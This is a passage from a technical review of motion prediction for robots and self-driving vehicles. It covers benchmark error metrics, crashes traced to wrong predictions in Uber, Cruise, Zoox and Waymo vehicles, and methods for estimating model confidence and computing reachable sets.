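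### Why a low average error does not establish safety

Developers usually compare predictors by average displacement error, which can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 95 per cent of drivers go straight and 5 per cent turn. One network is wrong by 0.5 metres for drivers who go straight and 10 metres for those who turn, while another is wrong by 1 metre and 2 metres respectively. The first has the lower average error, 0.98 metres against 1.05, but its predictions for turning drivers are too inaccurate for a car waiting to cross their path. Many benchmarks also score only the most accurate of six predicted trajectories, so a network can score well even if it gives that trajectory almost no probability.

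The average error also comes from recordings, in which the robot's choices have no effect. On the road, the robot acts on its predictions and people react to it, so each prediction influences the movements that the network has to predict next. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, called the resulting difference the dynamics gap. They ran eight predictors with two planners in a traffic simulator whose road users react to the car. Error on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance under either planner, but error measured while the car was driving correlated strongly with performance. They estimated that the dynamics gap accounted for 77 per cent of this inconsistency with one planner and 70 per cent with the other.

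Computing time also affected the driving score. In real time, constant-velocity extrapolation scored 0.753 and a network called HiVT scored 0.616. With 30 times as long to compute, they scored 0.761 and 0.753. The score weights safety, speed and comfort equally and counts any approach within one metre as a collision, so it measures driving quality more than crash risk.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues later connected pedestrian predictors to a planner and placed a simulated robot in recorded crowds. In the ETH scene, the robot had collisions in 20 per cent of 44 scenarios when it used the network with the lowest average error (1.14 metres), but in only 5 per cent when it used the network with the highest (4.08 metres). Chance may have played a part, because the difference is between about nine collisions and two. In two of the other three scenes, the most accurate network was among the safest.

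Their calibrated loss lowered the collision rate in ten of 16 comparisons and raised it in five. For the most accurate network in the ETH scene, it nearly tripled the average error, to 3.25 metres, but lowered the collision rate to 9 per cent. The robot also took about twice as long to reach its goal. Better calibration tends to reduce collisions, but neither calibration nor average error reliably predicts which network will be safer. The pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the robot did, so the test leaves out the reactions to the robot that Tran and colleagues found important.

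A learned predictor is not necessarily the cause of a rise in collisions. Chen and colleagues ran two rule-based planners, without MTR or Wayformer, in 4,420 of their Taiwanese scenarios. The planners' at-fault collision rates were 7.4 and 4.0 per cent, compared with 1.6 and 0.6 per cent on the nuPlan benchmark. Many of the collisions were sideways contacts with pedestrians or two-wheelers.

### Where more data and larger models have helped

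A predictor trained on a large dataset from elsewhere can outperform one trained on a smaller local dataset. Wayformer had a lower error on nuScenes after training on Waymo (2.67) than after training on nuScenes (2.99), although Chen and colleagues used only 30 per cent of the Waymo training data. MTR showed the opposite, with a higher error after training on Waymo (4.01) than on nuScenes (2.95). In *Beyond Features* (2025), a network trained on many recordings from Stuttgart outperformed one trained on fewer recordings from Sunnyvale, even in Sunnyvale. Training on the combined data gave the best results in both places.

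More data of the wrong kind helped much less. On the Taiwanese sites, Wayformer had an error of 10.75 after training on Waymo and 9.37 after training on the smaller nuScenes. Westny and colleagues found that their measure of similarity and the average speed of the road users explained transfer between datasets better than the number of recordings did. *DeepUrban* (2026) also reports that local data help. However, further training on local data can make a network worse at what it learned before. In 20 such tests by Westny and colleagues, performance on the earlier dataset tended to drop more when the two datasets had less in common. An operator who adapts a predictor to a new city therefore has to test it again in the old one.

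There is less evidence on larger or more complex models, because few of these comparisons change only the model. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) attributes better transfer between two large driving datasets partly to constraining the model to represent trajectories as polynomials. In *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Falqueto, Basei and colleagues (2026) used recordings of repetitive assembly work to compare two deep networks with a much simpler method that matches each movement to one of 100 typical gestures. The simple method had a mean error of 72 millimetres, against 101 and 111 for the networks, and a 95th percentile error of 182 millimetres, against 251 and 344. The networks received only a fifth of a second of past movement, which may have made their predictions less accurate.

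## Road crashes traced to wrong motion predictions

Investigators or the companies involved have cited a wrong prediction of another road user's movement in at least seven collisions of self-driving vehicles in the United States. Crashes usually have several causes, so it is harder to tell how much a wrong prediction contributed than it is in a simulation. The investigators' and companies' documents do not use the terms "observation model" and "prior" or give the predicted probabilities, so this section classifies each error by interpreting the events they describe.

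### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing from the car's left to its right, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

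The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software's prediction of her path depended on how it classified her. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. Pedestrians had no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, but the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

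| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
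| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it erased the evidence that she was moving sideways. At 3.9 seconds it had a short track but still predicted that she would move along the lane, so the goal it had assigned her apparently outweighed the little sideways movement in that track.

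Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of the paths the software predicted for the woman crossed the car's path, and the car slowed only slightly, for a planned turn further on. The software then planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer do this, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. After the delay, the software calculated that braking within its limit still could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. The car hit the woman at about 17 metres per second.

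The software's changing classification of her was a perception fault, but the observation model was also wrong. None of the classes the software gave her had a goal that led across the road, so her true goal was missing, like the window in the two-goal room. Lack of experience does not explain the omission, because Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, the operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters.

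The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It cited the software's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path in a separate finding, that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of the software's known limitations.

The braking rules also contributed. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded if Uber's software had not switched it off while driving. In the simulation, Volvo's system started to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but the result suggests that prompt braking could have prevented many such collisions even after a late warning.

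Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and added crossing away from a crosswalk to a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, and kept Volvo's system on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, predicted her crossing and braked in time to avoid her. The simulation tested all the software changes together, including better detection, so it does not show how much the new prediction rules would have helped on their own.

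### Drivers who did not turn or pull out

Most of the other cases come from recall filings. In a recall of self-driving software, the company formally reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and usually fixes the defect by updating its fleet's software.

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. This left the Cruise car stopped in the junction, in the way of the other driver, who left the turning lane, went straight on and hit its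 right rear.

The error looks mainly like a wrong prior. Most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right, so a right turn starts with a high probability there. But the car's speed was evidence against a turn. At 18 metres per second, a right turn with a radius of 15 metres would take a sideways acceleration of more than twice gravity, which ordinary tyres cannot provide. A driver planning to turn would have had to brake sharply first. If the software gave this evidence too little weight, its observation model was wrong as well.

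Cruise argued that the other driver's lane reasonably indicated a right turn, and the police put most of the blame on that driver. Even so, a self-driving car has to predict drivers who break the rules. Cruise temporarily stopped making such left turns and reduced the area where its cars drove. On 6 July it updated all 80 affected vehicles with software that, among other changes, improved predictions in similar conditions. Cruise determined that the new software would have avoided the crash.

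A prediction that another car would keep moving led to a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. An empty robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, was approaching a car edging out of a driveway at right angles to the road. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the defect to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car in this position will continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, Carrier Management (2025) reported, but the other car stopped and they collided. If the other car came from the right, the robotaxi would have passed behind it had that car kept moving. Nobody was injured.

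This prediction probably came from a wrong observation model, which treated a slow advance as stronger evidence of pulling out than it is, perhaps because the software counted one advance many times. Drivers often edge forward to get a better view and then wait. A prior that overestimated how often cars pull out of driveways could also have produced the prediction.

Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. One possible reason is that a slower vehicle has more time to recover from a wrong prediction. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 9 from 25 mph. Zoox stopped all driverless operations on the day of the crash and resumed two days later in areas where its vehicles stayed below 40 mph. It had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

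### An articulated bus and a pickup under tow

On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus had pulled out from a stop into the car's lane, and as it moved forward its rear section hid the front section from the car's sensors. The bus then slowed down. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. According to Cruise's account in The Robot Report, the car braked too late as a result and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

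The car had detected both sections of the bus before its sensors lost sight of the front one, and they could still see the rear one. Losing sight of the front was not a perception fault, since the sensors could not see through the bus. Because a joint connects the two sections, the rear slowing was strong evidence that the front was slowing too. The software used this connection to predict the rear section's motion from the front's, but apparently did not use it to correct its estimate of the front from the rear. This suggests that the observation model was wrong and gave too little weight to the movement the car could see.

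Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It updated the fleet on 25 March and later recalled the software on 300 vehicles. The company determined that the update would prevent a repeat, but the filing does not describe how the new prediction works.

The software of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, also wrongly predicted the motion of vehicles connected in an unusual way. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right, and the front left of a Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured, according to Waymo's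 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

Waymo (2024) attributed both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, which it blamed on the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. It did not describe the path the software had predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was facing, or that it would swing back into line behind the tow truck. In either case, the vehicle model was misspecified. Of the usual categories, a wrong observation model is the closest fit, although the mistake was probably in the dynamics, since nobody was steering the pickup.

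The second collision shows that cars in a fleet can repeat the same mistake. Both cars ran affected software, so the second car's prediction was not an independent check on the first's. Waymo began updating its vehicles on 20 December 2023 and had updated all 444 by 12 January 2024.

### Braking for a collision that was not coming

An overly cautious prediction can also cause a crash. On 28 April 2024 in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle, moving from the left to the right side of its lane. Zoox reported in its chronology for a later recall that the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard. The motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another motorcycle had hit a Zoox vehicle that braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, but Zoox did not attribute that braking to a wrong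 prediction.

The San Francisco error may have come from an observation model that spread the motorcycle's possible movements too widely, or from too large a safety margin around a sound prediction. The chronology does not give enough detail to tell which. Zoox updated its test vehicles on 30 July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis on 7 November.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

Many failures of self-driving vehicles have causes other than wrong motion predictions. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a perception fault: vehicles could lose track of a person lying right beside them and drive off. In 2026, Waymo filed recalls over vehicles driving into flooded roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*) and through freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*).

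In other recent cases, it is less clear whether wrong predictions were the cause. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, which followed a 2026 NHTSA investigation that cited 21 incidents, describes inaccurate sideways manoeuvres that Avride's own vehicles made "with high confidence". A wrong prediction of other road users is only one possible reason for them. The NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a student on foot, but its published account does not yet give a probable cause, so the crash cannot count as a prediction failure.

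The public record is a selected sample of wrong predictions. Cruise filed its 2022 report after NHTSA suggested it, and Zoox initially told the regulator that it did not consider its hard-braking problems defects, but later agreed to a recall. NHTSA reviewed the hard braking and found that Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions, one of which fell outside the regulator's crash-reporting rules. When the other driver swerves or the self-driving car corrects itself in time to avoid contact, there is usually no public report of the wrong prediction.

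Cruise's 2022 filing reports one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 to one in five million turns (a 95 per cent interval). Even an exact crash rate would not measure how often the software made the same wrong prediction, because it may have done so on many other turns without a collision.

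Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Some of these test cars may have braked for a hazard that the software had wrongly predicted, as the Zoox vehicle did, but the NTSB's summary does not give the cause of each collision.

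## Measuring during operation how well the model fits

A belief about goals depends only on how well the listed goals fit relative to one another, so it doesn't show when all of them fit badly. To detect this, Fisac and colleagues have the robot also estimate the model confidence β from the person's recent steps. This parameter sets how closely the person is expected to follow the assumed goal. When the person takes a step that is improbable at a high β, the robot's belief about β shifts towards lower values and its prediction spreads out.

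### Keeping a belief over β

The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. For the moment, let the parameter λ, such as the person's goal, be known. After observing action u in state x, the robot applies Bayes' rule to β:

b_new(β) = P(u | x; β, λ) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, λ) b(β′)

Between observations it moves the belief slightly towards an even one, because a model that fits badly during a detour may fit well again afterwards. To predict, it runs the human model forward for each β and averages the results:

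P(x at time t + τ) = Σ b(β) P(x at time t + τ; β, λ)

To illustrate the effect, suppose a person with a distant goal takes one-metre steps in any of eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and the robot considers only β = 0.1, 1 and 10. With the distance-based score, a step at an angle φ to the goal direction scores lower than a direct step by 1 − cos φ. A direct step then has a probability of 0.14, 0.27 or 0.90 for the three values of β, and a step at right angles to the left has a probability of 0.12, 0.10 or 0.00004. The person takes two direct steps and then two to the left, perhaps to get around something on the floor.

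| Step observed | Belief in β = 0.1 | Belief in β = 1 | Belief in β = 10 | Predicted chance that the next step is direct | Predicted chance that it goes 90° left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 44% | 7.4% |
| direct | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 69% | 3.3% |
| direct | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 84% | 1.0% |
| 90° left | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.004 | 24% | 10.5% |
| 90° left | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.000001 | 23% | 10.6% |

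After a single step to the left, the probability of β = 10 falls to nearly zero, because that step is about 2,400 times as probable at β = 1 as at β = 10. The predicted chance of another step to the left rises tenfold.

The table leaves out the fading of old evidence, which matters most when the person turns back towards the goal. Without fading, the robot must see 11 direct steps before its belief in β = 10 exceeds one half again. If it mixes in 5 per cent of a uniform belief before each update, it needs only three.

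If the goal is also unknown, the robot can keep a joint belief b(β, λ) over every combination of β and goal λ. This is practical for a short list of goals. When a parameter has too many possible values, Fisac and colleagues keep one running estimate of it and update the belief over β as if that estimate were correct. Their quadcopter does this for the person's walking speed. They also suggest re-estimating such a parameter when confidence falls.

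### Recorded walks and a simulated quadcopter

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, one per person in each of three settings. They replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to a set position. One version of the robot inferred β, and two others fixed it at 0.05 and 10. The team measured the flight time and the closest horizontal distance between the person and the quadcopter.

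In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew. All three versions kept similar distances and took similar times, so inferring β had no clear disadvantage when the model was right. The team had expected the robot with β = 0.05 to be slower, so this setting may have been too easy for vague predictions to slow it down.

The second setting added a coffee spill that the people avoided and the robot did not know about. The robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while both versions with a fixed β came closer. It also reached its goal sooner than they did.

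A robot with β fixed at 0.05 makes the most cautious predictions, so it is harder to see why it would come too close than why a robot with β fixed at 10 would. One possible reason is that a very wide prediction puts little probability in any one place. If the robot spread its prediction evenly over the 13.4-square-metre room, the 30-centimetre collision square would hold only 0.7 per cent of the probability. That is below the planner's limit of 1 per cent, although the allowance for tracking error would raise the figure.

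In the third setting, people walked in a triangle to two goals in the robot's model and then back to their starting point, which was not in the model as a goal. The three versions of the robot kept similar distances from the people, but the version that inferred β was several seconds faster than the others. The paper concludes that inferring β makes paths both safer and more efficient when an obstacle or a goal is missing from the model, but for the missing goal, the measurements support only the claim about efficiency.

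The team points out that the two fixed values are extremes. No version fixed β at an intermediate value such as 1, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from adapting β and how much from avoiding a bad fixed value. The people in the recordings also could not react to the quadcopter.

Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the work for a journal in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* and stated its guarantee more cautiously. They describe the robot's paths as collision-free with a chosen high probability only "to a good approximation".

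### What a single number leaves out

Lowering β widens the prediction in every direction, whichever way the person went. In the eight-direction example, the person has just taken two steps to the left, yet the robot gives another step to the left the same probability as a step to the right. The lower β reflects the model's poor fit but not the person's direction, so the robot keeps clear of both sides, including the one the person is moving away from.

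A steady error can also look like ordinary scatter. In the two-goal room, a person who walks to the window midway between the goals is always 45 degrees off the direct line to either one. In the Gaussian heading model, where β equals 1/σ², the σ that best explains a constant deviation of 45 degrees is 45 degrees, which is the value the designer already assumed. After 20 observations, the robot would consider a σ of 45 degrees more than 200 times as probable as one of 90 degrees (if old evidence does not fade and both were equally probable at first). It would detect no misfit and would keep predicting two narrow clouds with the person between them.

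This happens because the estimate of β uses single headings, each of which is unremarkable. Only their average would reveal the error.

The method works better if the designer has assumed too little scatter. If the model started with a σ of 22.5 degrees, the same walk would raise the estimate to 45 degrees. The prediction would widen, but it would still give the person's route very little probability.

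Sensor noise also affects β. If the robot doesn't account for the errors that noise causes in the computed headings, it will treat them as evidence that its model of the person is wrong.

### How soon the robot notices

The prediction widens only after a delay, because the robot has to observe several steps before its belief over β changes enough. If the robot compares only β = 1 for a reliable model and β = 0 for an unreliable one, it can start from even odds. In the eight-direction example, a step directly away from the goal then adds 1.24 to the log-odds of β = 0, so two such steps raise the probability that the model is unreliable above 0.90. A step at right angles adds only 0.24, so ten are needed. A step at 45 degrees makes the robot more confident in its model, even if the person is leaving for somewhere else. If the robot starts with a probability of only 0.1 that its model is unreliable,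 passing 0.90 takes four steps directly away from the goal, or 19 at right angles.

Bajcsy and colleagues used the same two values of β in the bookshop analysis described earlier, where the best-case detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds across 1,010 starting positions. Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where a person could walk directly away from it, and slowest in the cramped corners.

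A prior that favoured the model lengthened these times. A robot that has just watched someone walk predictably for several seconds favours the model in much the same way, though fading limits how confident it can become.

Bajcsy and colleagues advise designers to keep the robot more cautious around people in confined places. They add that a robot that replans more slowly than the best-case detection time cannot react fast enough to unmodelled behaviour.

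### Confidence in a learned predictor

A neural network has no β to adjust, but a robot can scale the spread of the network's output. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* does this for Trajectron++, a network that predicts a Gaussian distribution over another driver's steering rate and acceleration for each moment of the next three seconds. The method divides the variance by β, so β = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and 0.03, the lowest value in the main tests, makes the standard deviation 5.8 times as large.

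The car keeps a belief over these two values of β, starting from even odds. After each action by the other driver, it updates the belief by comparing the action's density under the original Gaussian with its density under the widened one. It then uses the average of the two values, weighted by the belief, so the β it uses can lie anywhere between them.

The other driver can reach more positions if the range of possible actions is wider, and recomputing the set of reachable positions on the road would take too long. The team trained a neural network in advance to represent this set for any limits on the driver's steering and acceleration within a certain range. While driving, the car only looks up the set for the current limits, which takes about 0.004 seconds.

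The method sets those limits by keeping only the central 7.5 per cent of each Gaussian's probability. At full confidence, this range extends about 0.09 standard deviations on either side of the mean. At β = 0.03, the lowest confidence, the range is wider but still covers only 41 per cent of the network's original distribution for each of the two controls. So even then, the limits exclude actions that are quite possible under the network's prediction. The reachable set is wider than one would expect from these figures, because it includes paths on which the driver holds an extreme value for the full three seconds. The team chose 7.5 per cent so that, at full confidence, the sets would resemble those from random samples of the network's predictions.

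In one of the two test scenes, a driver starts a U-turn from the rightmost lane while the self-driving car approaches the junction at 21 metres per second. Trajectron++ predicts that the driver will stay still or move off slowly. With the confidence estimate, the car detects the danger 52.5 metres before the stop line and stops in time, braking at 4.2 metres per second squared. Without it, the car detects the danger at 10.5 metres, brakes at 10 metres per second squared and still hits the other vehicle. The estimate lets the car detect the danger two seconds earlier, as it did in the scene with the driver who set off too early from a stop line.

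These results show that the method can work, but not how often it does. The team picked two rare manoeuvres from a dataset of 1,000 scenes and tuned the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in both. They did not test the method on other scenes or count how often the car would brake for a driver who posed no danger.

Confidence fell equally fast for every minimum β tested, but it recovered later when the minimum was higher, as expected from Bayes' rule. An action that exactly matches the prediction is 33 times as likely at β = 1 as at β = 0.03, but only 13 times as likely as at β = 0.075, so observing it restores less confidence when the minimum is 0.075.

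### Faster computation for several people

Averaging over every combination of β, goal and action is slow. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that robots in earlier demonstrations had to move slowly for this reason, and that the demonstrations involved at most two people. Their method estimates the average from 8,192 random samples. For each sample, the computer draws a β and a goal from the current belief, then repeatedly draws an action from the noisily rational model and moves the imagined person accordingly until it reaches the prediction horizon. The samples are independent, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel.

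With five values of β, ten goals and 96 possible actions, the method predicted ten steps for one person in 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 125 predictions a second. Plain Python code on an ordinary processor took 2.49 seconds, hence the reported 300-fold speed-up. Compiled code on the same ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor itself made the method about 29 times faster. If a person walks at 1.42 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second, the gap between them shrinks by 55 centimetres while the compiled code makes its prediction, and by 2 centimetres while the graphics processor does.

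Lu and colleagues then had a wheeled robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while people walked between goals. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system made 11 predictions a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. In a test with two people, eight goals and a different planner, the system made 45 predictions a second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second.

The team reports near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They do not say how many there were or compare the robot with one that predicts more slowly, so the tests demonstrate speed but do not measure safety. People also often changed their path because of the robot, and the model does not account for this.

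When several people were present, the predictions at first filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. The team responded by giving fast movements almost no probability for anyone the camera saw standing still. This frees up space but restores some of the overconfidence that a belief over β is meant to remove, because someone standing still can set off at any moment, and the robot would have predicted that step as nearly impossible.

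Faster computation also does not shorten the delay before the robot detects an error, because that delay depends on how informative the person's movements are. The camera in these tests located people 30 times a second, so making 125 predictions a second adds no new evidence about them.

### When no listed hypothesis fits

If a joint belief over β and λ puts β low for every value of λ, and not just for one particular goal, the true value of λ is probably missing from the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this into a test for robots that learn a task from people. The robot reports a problem if the most probable β is below a set threshold for every λ.

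In their example, a person guides a robot arm to show it how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three things the person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping the cup away from a laptop. Here λ is a set of weights on these three things.

- In a simulated perfect demonstration of staying close to the table, the robot identified the right weights and gave the highest available β the most probability.
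- A real person's demonstration of the same aim was less exact. The robot still found the right weights, but with a lower β and a less concentrated belief.
- In a simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the three aims, the belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

Such a comparison requires weights of a fixed overall size. Doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities for every action, so without that restriction a low β might only mean that the weights are large. The same problem arises with goals if the designer scales the score differently for each goal.

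Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore a correction it cannot explain. A robot crossing a stranger's path usually cannot ask, and it must not ignore the person, so the flag is useful mainly as a signal to switch to a wider prediction or slow down.

The test can also miss errors. A wrong hypothesis may explain the person's behaviour fairly well, so the remaining mismatch looks like slight noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the list of hypotheses grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain something that roughly fits. Only more varied input would then show that no single hypothesis explains everything. The walk to the window is an example, because the best β for both goals is the one the designer expected.

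### Adding models only when they are needed

A further option is to keep a long list of models in reserve and use only a few at a time. Ratner (2022), in *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models*, calls this an adaptive model set. At each step, the robot checks whether any model in its current set gives the latest measurement a reasonable likelihood. The threshold is the likelihood of a measurement two standard deviations from the predicted one. If every current model falls below it, the robot records a vote for expanding the set. Once a majority of the last few votes favour expansion, it tests the models on the full list against the recent measurements and adds those that perform best. It drops any model whose probability falls below 0.01. (The printed pseudocode has the inequality in the likelihood check the wrong way round.)

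Ratner tested this on a simulated person who walked through a hallway for about 15 seconds and changed goals three times. The robot chose among 20 possible goals. Ratner compared the results with those of a standard method that runs all the models continuously and allows for switches between them.

| Method | Time with the right goal identified | Time per update | Closest distance to the person |
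|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes one fixed goal | 0% | 2 ms | 0.19 m |
| Runs all models | 59.5% | 61 ms | 0.30 m |
| Adaptive model set | 66.0% | 30 ms | 0.32 m |
| Knows the true goal | 100% | 2 ms | 0.28 m |

The adaptive set halved the computing time and was slightly more accurate over 20 runs, but the robot was still wrong about the person's goal for about a third of the time, roughly five seconds of each walk. The distances are weak evidence about the value of recognising goals, because the robot that knew the true goal came slightly closer than the two that had to infer it. Every goal the simulated person chose was on the full list.

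Most of Ratner's other tests involve faults in robot arms, but one problem they cover also affects predictions of people. If the designer understates the sensor noise, a correct model will often seem to fail the likelihood check. In a test with a simulated three-joint arm, the true noise variance was three times the assumed one. With Gaussian noise, about 25 per cent of single readings would then fall more than two assumed standard deviations from the model's prediction, instead of 5 per cent. A majority vote over three readings would reduce these false alarms to about 15 per cent, and over seven readings to about 7 per cent.

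Ratner's results follow this pattern. The method that runs all the models identified the arm's true condition 49 per cent of the time. The adaptive set identified it 64 per cent of the time with one vote, 81 per cent with three and 89 per cent with seven. But the arm did not follow its planned joint movements any better. Its average joint error was 0.135 radians with one vote and 0.199 with seven, against 0.137 for the method that runs all the models. From five votes upwards, the adaptive set also began to lose its speed advantage, because the number of model sequences it has to test grows exponentially with the number of votes.

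Detection takes time here too. On a real arm with seven joints, the method took about one second to recognise that someone was holding a joint in place. It took three to five seconds to recognise contact with a table, partly because of friction that the models left out. When the arm had stopped, the method gave about equal probability to a locked joint and a working one, since a joint that is not supposed to move behaves the same either way. A person standing still likewise gives a robot little evidence about where they will go next.

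In another test with the three-joint arm, Ratner removed the correct model from the full list. The average error in the estimated joint positions rose from 0.045 to 0.124 radians, and the error in following the planned movement rose from 0.082 to 0.252. The method that runs all the models did about as badly. The adaptive set always adds the best available model, even if none meets the likelihood threshold. So if the person is walking to a goal that is missing from the full list too, the robot will replace one wrong goal with another.

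## Using the model only to rule out unlikely actions

Estimating the model confidence β takes time, and it does not help when a person walks to a window midway between g₁ and g₂, because none of their headings looks unusual. Bansal and colleagues proposed a predictor that does not need to detect that the model is wrong. The robot uses its human model only to rule out actions that are too unlikely to plan for, and treats the rest as equally possible. The resulting prediction is wider than an ordinary Bayesian one but narrower than the full reachable set.

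### From a mixture of models to a set of positions

The robot starts from the joint state z = (x, b), the person's position together with the robot's belief. It averages the observation models for the different parameter values, weighted by the belief, to get a single density for each action:

p(u | z) = Σ b(λ) P(u | x; λ)

It then keeps only the actions whose density is at least the action threshold δ:

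U(z) = { u : p(u | z) ≥ δ }

After this step, the exact densities no longer matter. At δ = 0.2, a heading with a density of 0.21 counts as much as one with a density of 0.50.

Each action in U(z) leads to a new joint state. The person moves, and the belief changes as it would if the robot had really observed that action. The new belief gives a new mixture and therefore a new set of allowed actions. The robot repeats this up to its prediction horizon, and the joint states that can arise at time τ make up the belief-augmented reachable set, S(τ). The planner needs only positions, so the robot finally discards the beliefs:

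K_δ(τ) = { x : (x, b) is in S(τ) for some belief b }

In the two-goal room, this projects a three-dimensional set onto the floor. The planner then avoids K_δ(τ) as it would avoid K_ε(τ). The two sets are the same when both thresholds are zero.

When the threshold is above zero, the two methods differ most for the person walking between the goals. A Bayesian prediction multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, so it gives almost no probability to a long walk straight ahead, as in the earlier example. The set-based method checks each step separately. If walking straight ahead passes the threshold at every step, the whole path stays in the set, however long it is.

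### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

There are infinitely many sequences of allowed actions, so the robot cannot try them one by one. Bansal and colleagues compute the whole set at once by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation from optimal control:

∂V(τ, z)/∂τ + max over u in U(z) of [ ∇V(τ, z) · f(z, u) ] = 0, with V(0, z) = l(z)

- V(τ, z) is a number for each joint state z and each time τ ahead. It is zero or negative exactly when z belongs to S(τ).
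- l(z) describes the starting point. It is zero or negative inside a small ball around the current joint state and positive outside.
- f(z, u) is the rate at which the joint state changes when the person takes action u. It combines the person's velocity with the belief equation used earlier for the time to learn.
- ∇V is the gradient of V, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V rises along the motion.

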